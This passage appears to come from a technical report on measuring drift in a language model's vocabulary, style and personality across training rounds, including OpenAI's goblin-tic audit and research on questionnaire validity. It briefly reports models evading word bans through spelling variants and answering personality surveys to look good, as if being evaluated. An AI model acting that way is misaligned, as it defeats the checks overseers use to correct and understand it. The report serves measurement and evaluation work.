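$$\delta = \log\frac{y_A + a}{n_A - y_A + a} - \log\frac{y_B + a}{n_B - y_B + a}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_A + a} + \frac{1}{y_B + a}}}.$$

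A common choice for $a$ is 0.5. One refinement uses a larger $a$ for words that are common in a large background corpus, which moves the scores of everyday words towards no difference when the evidence is weak. With $a = 0.5$ and a million words on each side, three invented words would score as follows.

| Uses in model text | Uses in comparison text | Ratio | Smoothed log-odds $\delta$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
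| 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.47 | 1.6 |
| 55 | 20 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| 300 | 150 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 6.9 |

The ratio and $z$ rank the words in opposite orders. The ratio measures the size of the difference, and $z$ measures how sure we can be that a difference exists, so a search should report both.

Juzek used a similar score, the logarithm of the ratio between two smoothed shares, and ignored any word that appeared in fewer than 20 of the model's texts. Among 100,000 English news sentences, "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human continuations and 5,180 of the model's. "Additionally" appeared in none of the human continuations and 421 of the model's, yet it ranked higher. Its smoothed ratio of 843 depends heavily on the 0.5 added to each count. Adding 1 instead would cut that ratio to 422 but lower the ratio for "emphasize" only from 314 to 305.

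An open search also tests thousands of words at once. Under Holm's correction, the strongest word needs a $z$ of about 3.0 on a 17-item watch list and about 4.7 in an open search of 20,000 words. The rise from 20 to 55 would therefore be significant for a word on the watch list but not for one found by the open search. The two methods work best together. At each round, the evaluator can run the open search on half of the prompts, add the top terms to the watch list, and test them on the other half.

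### Choosing the human baseline

The human text should match the model's in genre. *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history* (Dolan, 2026) describes a preprint that found early signs that models overuse the "This is not a course. It is a journey" figure in some genres and underuse it in others. An average over all genres could therefore make a model look normal. A mismatch in genre can also exaggerate a model's habits. For single words, Paech and colleagues compared model-written fiction with wordfreq, a list of word frequencies in general language, where invented character names are naturally rare. Their ratio of 85,513 for "Elara" therefore combines the model's overuse of the name with the difference between stories and other writing. For phrases, they used a fairer match of human stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg.

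Human text that also matches the prompt is harder to find. SlopBench's reference texts include tweets from around 2009 and emails by Enron employees, and Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that none of them shows what a person would have written for a given task. Juzek cut human sentences in half, had the model continue the first half, and used the real second half as the human answer to the same prompt. Juzek and Ward did the same with 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020. Of the 814 words that Llama used significantly more after post-training than before it, 813 were also significantly more common in the post-trained model's text than in the real second halves. Comparing a later model with an earlier one can thus find much the same tics as comparing it with human writing. But it cannot find tics that both models share, so round 0 needs its own human comparison.

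Old advice-forum answers to similar questions could serve as the baseline for an assistant. They are the wrong baseline for a persona, though, because a poetic assistant, for example, should use more imagery than a forum poster. For a persona, the developer could ask writers to answer some of the test prompts in the intended character. If ten writers each answered 30 prompts at 200 words per answer, they would produce 60,000 words, which is enough to judge common phrases but not a word that people use 20 times per million. This small set works best alongside a large one that matches the prompts and character less closely.

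The date of the human corpus matters because recent writing contains a lot of model output. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites other researchers' estimates that language models had modified 22% of the text in computer science papers by September 2024, and 9% in mathematics. Suppose people use a word 5 times per million and the model uses it 100 times, a ratio of 20. If a fifth of the "human" corpus comes from a similar model, the baseline rises to $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 100 = 24$ per million, and the ratio falls to about 4. If a share $q$ of the corpus is contaminated, the measured ratio cannot exceed $1/q$, so in this corpus even a word that humans never use would have a ratio of 5.

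Detectors that remove model-written text would not fully solve this, because people have started to use the words themselves. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a brief chat with a bot led participants to adopt some of its words. Juzek found that the 20 words GPT-4.1-mini overused most became more common in news between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024 in 26 of 34 languages.

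The safest baseline is text from shortly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Juzek used news from 2020 and 2021. Whichever period the baseline comes from, an evaluator should disregard words whose frequency differs only because of that period's topics, such as the pandemic in news from those years.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) is the most detailed public account of a developer tracing a verbal tic to character training. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added a system prompt to their conversations. The prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor who undercuts pretension. The model began to describe all sorts of things as goblins and gremlins. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including a remark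 that ovens are "filthy little goblins".

OpenAI's audit ran in this order:

1. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar with them. OpenAI started counting specific tics, and a safety researcher who had run into goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to add both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find the level especially alarming.
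2. With GPT-5.4, the words became much more common. OpenAI split its traffic by personality and found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all "goblin" mentions.
3. Staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a reward signal scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. They compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the creature versions higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets.
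4. They then tracked mentions during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rate without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as the rate with it, although the reward applied only to the Nerdy condition.
5. Finally, they searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. Further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics as well, whereas most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

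In step 2, Nerdy had $66.7 / 2.5 \approx 26.7$ percentage points of mentions for each point of responses, and everything else had $33.3 / 97.5 \approx 0.34$. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. This shows where the habit was concentrated but not why, since people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games. The comparison in step 3 addresses that objection by holding the task constant. However, 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured creatures, and the post doesn't give the size of that preference or the number of datasets.

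Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of scientific abstracts that differed in how many of the words Llama overuses they contained. Readers preferred the version with more of these words only 52.4% of the time, even though they were shown the pairs with the largest differences. Training on many thousands of such choices could still turn this slight preference into a habit, and a reward that favours goblins could work the same way.

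OpenAI described a feedback loop that could then keep the habit going. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, developers reuse model outputs as SFT data, and the next model produces the tic more readily. The last two steps amount to a round of self-generated training. However, the reward started the habit, and OpenAI reported no experiment that removed the SFT step, so we can't tell how much reusing model outputs added.

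OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins or "other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

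The text of OpenAI's post gives shares and relative changes but no absolute rates. A rise of 175% could be from 20 to 55 uses per million words, or from 0.2 to 0.55, and probably only the first would bother anyone. PC Gamer reported that mentions rose 3,881% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 under the Nerdy personality, but Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, reported a nearly 40-fold rise as if it applied to ChatGPT as a whole. If Nerdy accounted for two thirds of the mentions at GPT-5.4, and the rate elsewhere had stayed level, a 40-fold rise within Nerdy would have meant slightly less than a threefold rise overall.

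### Substitutes, legitimate uses and rare words

When a developer suppresses a word, the model can use a close substitute. Paech and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models got around word bans with small spelling changes or related forms. Similarly, Juzek cites evidence that models' most visible verbal tics may have declined after public attention while other words they favour kept rising. Suppose a filter cuts "goblin" from 55 uses per million to 5 while "imp" and "sprite" together rise from 2 to 50. A watch list with only "goblin" on it would show a fall of over 90%, but the model would still use creature metaphors almost as often, 55 times per million instead of 57. The evaluator should count the whole family of words as one item and repeat the open search after any fix, since a new substitute won't be on the list.

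Counting legitimate uses of a word or phrase along with tics can hide growth in the tics as well as exaggerate it. To separate the two, an evaluator can read a random sample of 100 hits from each round and mark which ones are tics. Suppose 30 of 100 are idle metaphors at round 0 and 80 of 100 at round 1. If the total rate rises from 20 to 55 per million, idle metaphors rise more than sevenfold, from 6 to 44 per million, while legitimate uses fall from 14 to 11. The overall ratio of 2.75 greatly understates the growth in idle metaphors. The evaluator should not know which round each hit came from, because deciding whether a metaphor is idle is partly a matter of taste.

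A rare word can also become much more common without readers noticing. In 300-word answers, a word used 20 times per million words appears in about one answer in 170, and a word used 55 times per million appears in about one in 60. Someone reading ten answers a day would go from seeing it every two or three weeks to seeing it every six days. But if it kept growing by the same factor, it would reach about 1,140 uses per million by round 4, or one answer in three. Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'* reports that by GPT-5.4 some users complained of goblins in "almost every conversation". A steady ratio well above 1 therefore deserves attention even when the word is still rare.

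Small tests will miss a word at that early stage. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from shortly before OpenAI's explanation, describes an attempt to reproduce the tic with ten answers per prompt. Without a system prompt, five GPT models asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure mentioned goblins in only two of 50 answers. The writer took the results as evidence against a training artefact, but OpenAI's post soon pointed to one. Even a word that occurs in a quarter of a model's answers has about a 6% chance of being absent from ten of them. For a word that occurs in one answer in 170, an evaluator needs about 500 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

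## Measuring how far the overall writing style has moved

A model's prose can change in many small ways, such as using slightly fewer articles, addressing the reader more often and opening more sentences with "so", even when no word on a watch list shows an unusual ratio. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style from countable features, combines such differences into one distance between texts. Scholars developed it mainly to work out who wrote disputed works. It relies heavily on function words such as "the", "of" and "you", which carry little content, appear often even in modest samples, and are hard for a writer to control deliberately.

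### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows published the best-known stylometric distance in 2002. The evaluator takes the $n$ most frequent words in a set of reference texts and turns the frequency of each into a standardised score:

$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of a text's words that are word $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that share across the reference texts. Burrows's Delta is the mean absolute difference between the scores of two texts:

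$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i^{A} - z_i^{B}\right|.$$

Suppose the list has only three words, "you", "which" and "so", and the reference is average human writing, which scores zero on each. The round 1 model scores 0.5, −0.4 and 0.9, so its Delta from human writing is $(0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6$. At round 3 the scores are 1.2, −0.9 and 1.5, so Delta is 1.2, twice as far from the human average as at round 1.

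Real word lists are much longer. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) compared several versions of Delta on novels in three languages and on 639 Russian works, and the best versions performed steadily with lists of 500 to 2,000 words. Those texts are long, and rarer words hardly appear in an assistant's short answers, so a list of 100 to 200 words is safer there.

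Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the mean $\mu_i$ cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The reference texts therefore affect the distance only through the choice of words and through $\sigma_i$, and the evaluator should fix both before round 1. Recomputing $\sigma_i$ from each round's answers would change the scale. If a model's answers became more alike and $\sigma_i$ halved, the same gap in frequency would produce twice the Delta. Stein and Argamon also conclude that Delta suits only documents of one well-defined type, so advice, emails and stories each need their own reference and their own distance.

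Unlike trait scores, Delta averages absolute values, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling, and Delta is above zero even between two batches of answers from the same model. The trial run at round 0 measures this noise floor. The floor is higher for short texts, because word counts vary more in proportion to their size. A word that makes up 1% of a model's prose appears about 3 times in a 300-word answer, give or take 1.7, but about 360 times in 120 pooled answers of that length, give or take 19. For this reason, *Voice Under Revision* (2026), whose texts averaged 244 words, relied mainly on short sequences of characters.

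Comparison with human texts helps show whether a Delta is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a single reference text is typically about 0.8 from the human average on a long word list, and two unrelated reference texts are about 1.1 apart. A model at 0.6 is then closer to the average than most individual human texts, and one at 1.2 is well outside the usual range, if the samples are the same size. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses a similar comparison, dividing the gap between model and human text by the standard error of the differences between consecutive chunks of human text.

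### Three distances on one plot

Distance to human text, to round 0, and to the previous round can each be misleading on its own. To continue the example, suppose the round 0 model scores 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, and the round 2 model scores 0.8, −0.7 and 1.2.

| Round | Distance to human text | Distance to round 0 | Distance to previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
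| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Someone who looked only at the last column would see three equal, modest steps. The other columns show that all three went the same way, away from human writing. Other runs would look different:

- If the distance to the previous round shrinks to the noise floor while the other two level off, the model has settled into a new style.
- If the distance to round 0 grows but the distance to human text does not, the style is moving sideways. A model with scores of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.4 is also 0.6 from human writing, exactly like the round 1 model, yet the two are 0.33 apart.
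- If the distance to human text falls as the distance to round 0 grows, the prose is becoming more ordinary. That is good news for an assistant that started out full of tics, and probably bad news for a poetic persona.
- If each step is large but the distance to round 0 stays small, the model is wandering around its starting point, which suggests that the training batches are too small or too noisy.

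Cosine Delta, a variant of Burrows's Delta, helps to distinguish an exaggerated style from a different one. It compares the directions of two sets of scores, measured from the human average, and ignores their size. Rounds 1 and 3 in the table are 0.6 apart on Burrows's Delta but only about 0.01 apart on Cosine Delta, because round 3 overuses and underuses the same words as round 1, but roughly twice as strongly. Large distances on both measures would mean that the model had picked up different habits.

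### Finding the words behind a distance

A rise in Delta doesn't tell a developer whether the model became warmer, more formal or more repetitive. Delta is a sum, though, so the evaluator can list each word's contribution. Pronin and Kazartsev write the contribution of word $i$ as

$$\delta_i = \frac{\left|p_i^{A} - p_i^{B}\right|}{\sigma_i},$$

and sort the list from largest to smallest, marking which text uses the word more. In the three-word example, "so" accounts for half of the distance between round 1 and human writing.

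They also checked that such a list is stable. For the words that separate Tolstoy from Dostoevsky, shortening the vocabulary from 3,000 words to 2,800 left 29 of the top 30 in place, and lengthening it to 3,200 left 28. They also resampled the documents, and found that removing the top words brought the two novelists' styles closer together. An evaluator can do the same by resampling prompts and keeping only the words that stay near the top. Sequences of three to five words make the list easier to interpret. Tolstoy's included the Russian for "in a frame of mind", while Dostoevsky's were full of "some sort of" and "somehow".

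Even a stable list needs interpretation. If "I", "my" and "again" lead the list for a remorseful persona, the model may be apologising more or telling more anecdotes about itself. The list also leaves out rare words. With Delta averaged over 500 words, a rise of 5 in one word's score adds only 0.01, so a large increase in one verbal tic can go unnoticed. Counts of individual words are therefore still necessary.

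### Grammatical profiles and style embeddings

A grammatical profile measures sentence structure directly, by counting constructions per thousand words, whereas function words are indirect evidence of it. Many researchers use a set of nearly 70 features based on the linguist Douglas Biber's work. The Delta formula works on the rates of these features as it does on word frequencies.

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarizes a study in which models continued 500-word human passages. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses ("smiling at the clerk, she paid") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations ("the implementation of" instead of "implementing") 1.5 to 2 times as often. The Llama base models, without this training, wrote more like people. A classifier that chose among six models and a human was right 66% of the time,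 compared with 14% for guessing.

Some of these shifts affect how personal the writing feels. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with models had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives compared with essays by people. Models that made only minimal edits still cut pronouns by 31–56%, whereas people revising essays rarely changed any word class by more than 5%. A warm persona whose pronouns fall like this over the rounds is worth checking, even if its trait score is steady.

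Style profiles depend on genre, so *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares 67 features separately for conversation, research papers, how-to guides, stories and news, looking at each feature's spread as well as its average. For scientific text, *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that model paraphrases contain more negations and adverbial clauses than the originals, and fewer conjunctions. Grammar alone is also a limited measure of style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on only an author's function words, or only the content words, could still pick up that author's patterns, but models trained on only sequences of word classes struggled to separate most authors.

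A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, such that texts in a similar style get similar numbers. Most of these networks are trained on pairs of texts. LUAR, for example, learns to place texts by the same Reddit user close together and texts by different users far apart. CISR uses texts by one author on different topics, so that topic is less useful for recognizing the author, and StyleDistance uses artificial examples designed to separate style from topic.

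*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compares 40 ways of representing text on 96 datasets and finds no overall winner. LUAR was best at finding other texts by the same author, while StyleDistance was much better at ordering texts by style. General-purpose embeddings, which represent meaning, did badly. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the leading ones, scored 34.7, against 50.8 for the best style embedding and 36.5 for a plain count of function words. An evaluator who used such an embedding to track style would mostly detect changes of subject.

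Rivera Soto and colleagues also found that handling long texts differently substantially changed the rankings, so the rule for splitting long answers should be kept fixed along with the other settings. The larger drawback is that a style embedding doesn't show which words account for the distance it measures. It is most useful as a check on Delta, since it can capture tone and sentence rhythm that a word list misses.

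### Topic, length and formatting

Identical prompts keep the topic only roughly constant. A model that becomes more playful may answer a budgeting question with a story about a squirrel, which brings in names, past tenses and "he". The literature review in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes evidence that style and content may not be fully separable, and methods that hide the content words before comparing texts. Running the comparison with and without content words takes little extra work. If the distance nearly disappears when they are hidden, it mostly reflected subject matter. Any distance that remains may still reflect a change of genre, because stories and instructions use different function words.

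Sample length affects both the noise floor and the vocabulary size, since a longer sample tends to contain more distinct words. Each round should therefore contribute the same number of words. Taking a fixed number of words from the start of each answer does this but gives too much weight to openings. Drawing whole sentences at random until the sample reaches a fixed size avoids that problem for word counts, but it disrupts any measure that depends on sentence order.

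A model that switches from paragraphs to lists will move on Delta even if its sentences stay the same, because bullet points are often fragments without articles or pronouns. *SCAR* (2024) counts headers and bullet points as part of style, and users would probably agree. It makes sense to compute the distance on the full answers and again on the running prose alone, and to report the share of answers that contain lists. If Delta is 0.9 on the full answers and 0.4 on the prose, the change in layout explains much of the movement.

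### Measures of lost variety

Two rounds can have the same average style but differ widely in how much their answers vary. If a model used to write ten distinct answers to a prompt and now writes ten versions of the average one, the Delta computed on the pooled text might be close to the noise floor.

Entropy measures how evenly a model uses the sentence constructions open to it. If construction $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the total,

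$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

Four constructions used equally often have an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them takes 85% of the uses and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits, the same as for 1.8 equally common constructions. A simple count would still be four, because all four remain in use.

Without any grammatical analysis, an evaluator can measure how much a model's answers to one prompt vary by averaging the distance between every pair of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The evaluator should compute this average once with a style embedding and once with a meaning embedding, because ten stories can share a plot but differ in wording. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a metric that showed the same plot elements recurring across a model's stories, but rarely across human ones. In their own trait experiments, Roe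 and colleagues tracked sentence length and branching factor, which is roughly the number of next words that remain likely.

An assistant's own spread in style at round 0 is a fairer baseline than the spread among human writers. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, applied Delta with 100 words to 250 stories by online workers and 130 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, all written to the same two prompts. Each model's stories clustered tightly, GPT-4's more so than GPT-3.5's, while the human stories spread out. Newer models can behave the same way. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by four of six models, including GPT 5.2 and DeepSeek 3.2, lay further from the human reviews and varied less than those of the other two. But O'Sullivan compared many people with individual models, so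 part of the human spread is just the difference between people. An assistant with a consistent character should vary less than that.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) kept the subject matter fixed by having three models rewrite 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research papers from before ChatGPT. It then compared how much linguistic complexity varied among the originals and among the rewrites. The rewrites kept nearly the same meaning, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95. The same design could work for character training, with each round's model rewriting the same set of texts.

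The slope of the word-frequency curve is harder to interpret. In natural text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to its rank raised to the power $-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ close to 1, so the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. A lower $\alpha$ means a flatter curve, in which common words dominate less. For example, when $\alpha$ falls from 1.07 to 0.82, the frequency of the hundredth most common word rises from about 0.7% of the top word's frequency to 2.3%. Researchers often treat a falling $\alpha$ as a sign of lost variety, but variety is lost only if the rarest words have disappeared, so reports should give the slope together with the number of distinct words in a sample of fixed size.

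### Ten generations of self-training

Guo and colleagues used most of these variety measures on two 7-billion-parameter base models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They call each round a generation. Generation 0 was 50,000 human-written passages of 100 to 300 tokens. In each later generation, the current model wrote 50,000 new passages by continuing 50-token prompts, and the researchers trained the next model on those passages. They used the restarted design and five seeds per condition described earlier.

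They also compared three filters. One kept every passage, and one kept a random 70%. The third, a quality filter, kept the 70% that a larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored highest on whether a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its statements agreed with each other, and whether a summary kept its meaning. For human reference values, they sampled 50,000 passages each from the British National Corpus, Wikipedia and a collection of web pages.

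Their main measure was systematicity, the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in grammatical form. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" describe the same kind of event with the same structure, and a text where this is the rule scores high. These are the LLaMA-2 averages:

| Generation | Systematicity, no filter | Systematicity, quality filter | Distinct words, no filter |
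|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 28,412 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 26,831 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 23,247 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 19,863 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16,541 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 14,209 |

Without a filter, systematicity rose to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. The quality filter kept it at 0.48 and the vocabulary at 22,847 words. With the random filter, systematicity ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter, so discarding text alone did not prevent the decline. Mistral's systematicity also rose and then fell, from a peak of 0.48 in generation 3 to 0.34. To test whether the early rise came only from removing noise in human text, the researchers also started from artificial passages with perfectly regular grammar. Systematicity still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

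Guo and colleagues tracked 50 construction types and found that rare ones faded first. By generation 10, the rarest quarter kept 32% of their original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Their software was less accurate on rare constructions, but correcting for that would raise the lower figure only to about 39%. Inversions such as "said the old man" faded by generation 2 and rhetorical questions by generation 3, whereas plain subject-verb-object sentences lasted throughout. A playful or dramatic persona relies on inversions and rhetorical questions. Irregular verb forms also became 43% less common, as the models began to write "wringed" for "wrung".

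A developer who stopped at generation 3 or 5 would have reported an improvement, and one who stopped at about generation 6 would have found the score back where it started. Comparing the score with human text would not have revealed the problem either, because the human average was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between corpora, and even the peak was within the normal range. The vocabulary, however, shrank at every measurement and was 13% smaller at generation 3 than at generation 1. A measure that can rise before it falls needs a second measure that moves in one direction, and enough rounds to pass the peak. The quality filter's benefit was also not clear at first, since the difference between 0.49 and 0.47 at generation 3 was not significant.

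How many rounds are enough depends on the set-up. Lowering the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.5 moved the peak earlier, to generation 2, while raising it to 1.0 delayed the peak to generation 4. Using only 5,000 passages moved it to generation 1 or 2. Character training might use 12,000 transcripts a round, as Maiya and colleagues' single round did, but the timing may not carry over, because Guo and colleagues trained base models on continuations of ordinary text, with no constitution or target trait. All five of their predictions held in both models, which is unusually tidy. A continued run might also lose variety sooner.

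## Scoring a trait with questionnaires and judge models

An evaluator can test whether a model has become warmer or more playful by giving it a personality questionnaire, in which it rates itself, or by having a judge model rate its answers to ordinary prompts. Psychologists have long used questionnaires with people, but questionnaires have mostly failed to predict how language models behave.

### How a questionnaire works

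The best-known questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) lists two of them, the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 300-item IPIP-NEO, among the tests researchers often give to language models. Each item is a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and the model replies with a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, so the evaluator subtracts those answers from 6. Each trait's score is the average over its items.

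Suppose a model gives 4 to "talkative", 4 to "outgoing", 2 to "reserved" and 3 to "quiet". After reversal the last two become 4 and 3, so the extraversion score is 3.75. Because a model's answers vary, researchers ask it each item many times. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used three system prompts, three temperatures and three repeats, for 27 answers per item. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked each item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

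Several things can change the score without any change in the trait. One is that language models tend to agree with whatever statement they get. Contreras cites a study in which this shifted answers by as much as 1.5 points on a five-point scale. Reversed items protect against it. If all four answers above rise by a point, they become 5, 5, 3 and 4, and the average after reversal is still 3.75. A questionnaire with only "talkative" and "outgoing" would have risen from 4 to 5. If a round of training makes a model more likely to agree with any statement, a questionnaire without reversed items will show a rise in every trait it covers.

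The order of the options also affects a model's answers. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) proposed that a test is reliable only if the answers stay the same when the options are reordered, and the models of that time failed. Asking every item in both orders and averaging the scores cancels a steady preference for, say, the last option. The effect of rewording is harder to correct for. Contreras cites evidence that one model can produce nearly opposite profiles when the prompt is paraphrased.

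Models also tend to give answers that make them look good. In a study that Contreras summarises, scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations as a model saw more items, and the shift was larger for more capable models. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes the concern that models treat a survey as an evaluation and answer accordingly. Asking one item per conversation stops the effect from building up, although a single item can still look like a test.

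### Reliability and validity

An instrument is reliable if it gives the same reading when nothing has changed. The simplest check is to give the questionnaire twice and compare. Another is internal consistency, or how far the items of one trait agree with each other, which psychologists usually report as Cronbach's alpha. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, its standardised form is

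$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}.$$

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give an alpha of 0.81, and twenty give 0.90. Psychologists often treat 0.7 or 0.8 as good enough. But when all the items are worded in the same direction, a habit of agreeing also raises their correlations, and *ActTraitBench* (2026) notes that this can make alpha misleading for language models. It also cites evidence that leading models often have poor test-retest reliability.

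A score is valid if it reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Two tests of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). The score should also match an outside standard such as human ratings (criterion validity) and predict what the model will do (predictive validity).

Even a reliable and valid questionnaire may be too coarse to measure the change from one round to the next. Suppose a set of models has a standard deviation of 0.5 points on some trait, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1. The reliability is $0.25/(0.25+0.01)$, or about 0.96, because the differences between models are large compared with the noise. But if one round of training moves a single model by 0.05 points, the change is half the standard deviation of the noise.

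### Self-reports and behaviour

Maiya and colleagues avoided questionnaires in their character-training experiments, citing two studies. In one, *Can LLM "Self-report"?* (Zou, Wang et al., 2024), 500 people used 500 chatbots with designed personalities. Different questionnaires agreed well with each other, at about 0.85, but only weakly with users' impressions of the chatbots.

Han and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with behaviour on tasks adapted from psychology, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. About 24% of the links they tested between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they told models to be agreeable, the models' self-rated agreeableness rose sharply, but sycophancy, which the researchers expected to rise too, barely changed.

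Two objections to this evidence are that Big Five scores predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, where correlations rarely exceed 0.20, and that human traits may not describe how language models differ. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, takes up the first objection. It replaced broad traits with questions about the exact behaviour that the next task would test, such as how carefully the model intended to flip cards. The researchers gave these questions to 11 models, either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The table lists the correlations between self-report and behaviour, and how consistent each behaviour was between the two settings.

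| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match of behaviour across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

On the first three tasks, the best Big Five trait reached only 0.06 to 0.07, even in the same conversation. Specific questions work better, but much of their advantage comes from having the model's earlier answers in the conversation. For sycophancy, that advantage disappeared when the task moved to a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected the negative link for implicit bias, which also occurs in people, but a developer who relied on the self-report would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A questionnaire should also never share a conversation with the behavioural test, because it changes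 the behaviour being measured.

Contreras addressed the second objection by writing 300 items about things that assistants do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers of 25 models fell into five groups of related items, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended answers from the same models, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The average correlation between self-report and human rating was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Raters agreed most about guardedness, but its correlation with self-report was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

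A sample of 25 models is small, and Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The human ratings were also noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. If the ratings have reliability $r_{yy}$, a perfect self-report would correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{r_{yy}}$. That limit was between 0.55 and 0.78 for the five traits, so noise in the ratings does not explain an average correlation of 0.09.

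In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), Bai and colleagues argue that the strictest statistical tests of questionnaires are the wrong standard for language models, because human populations often fail them when researchers compare countries. They may well be right about those tests, but they study models that play human characters in social simulations. Their argument does not bear on whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour.

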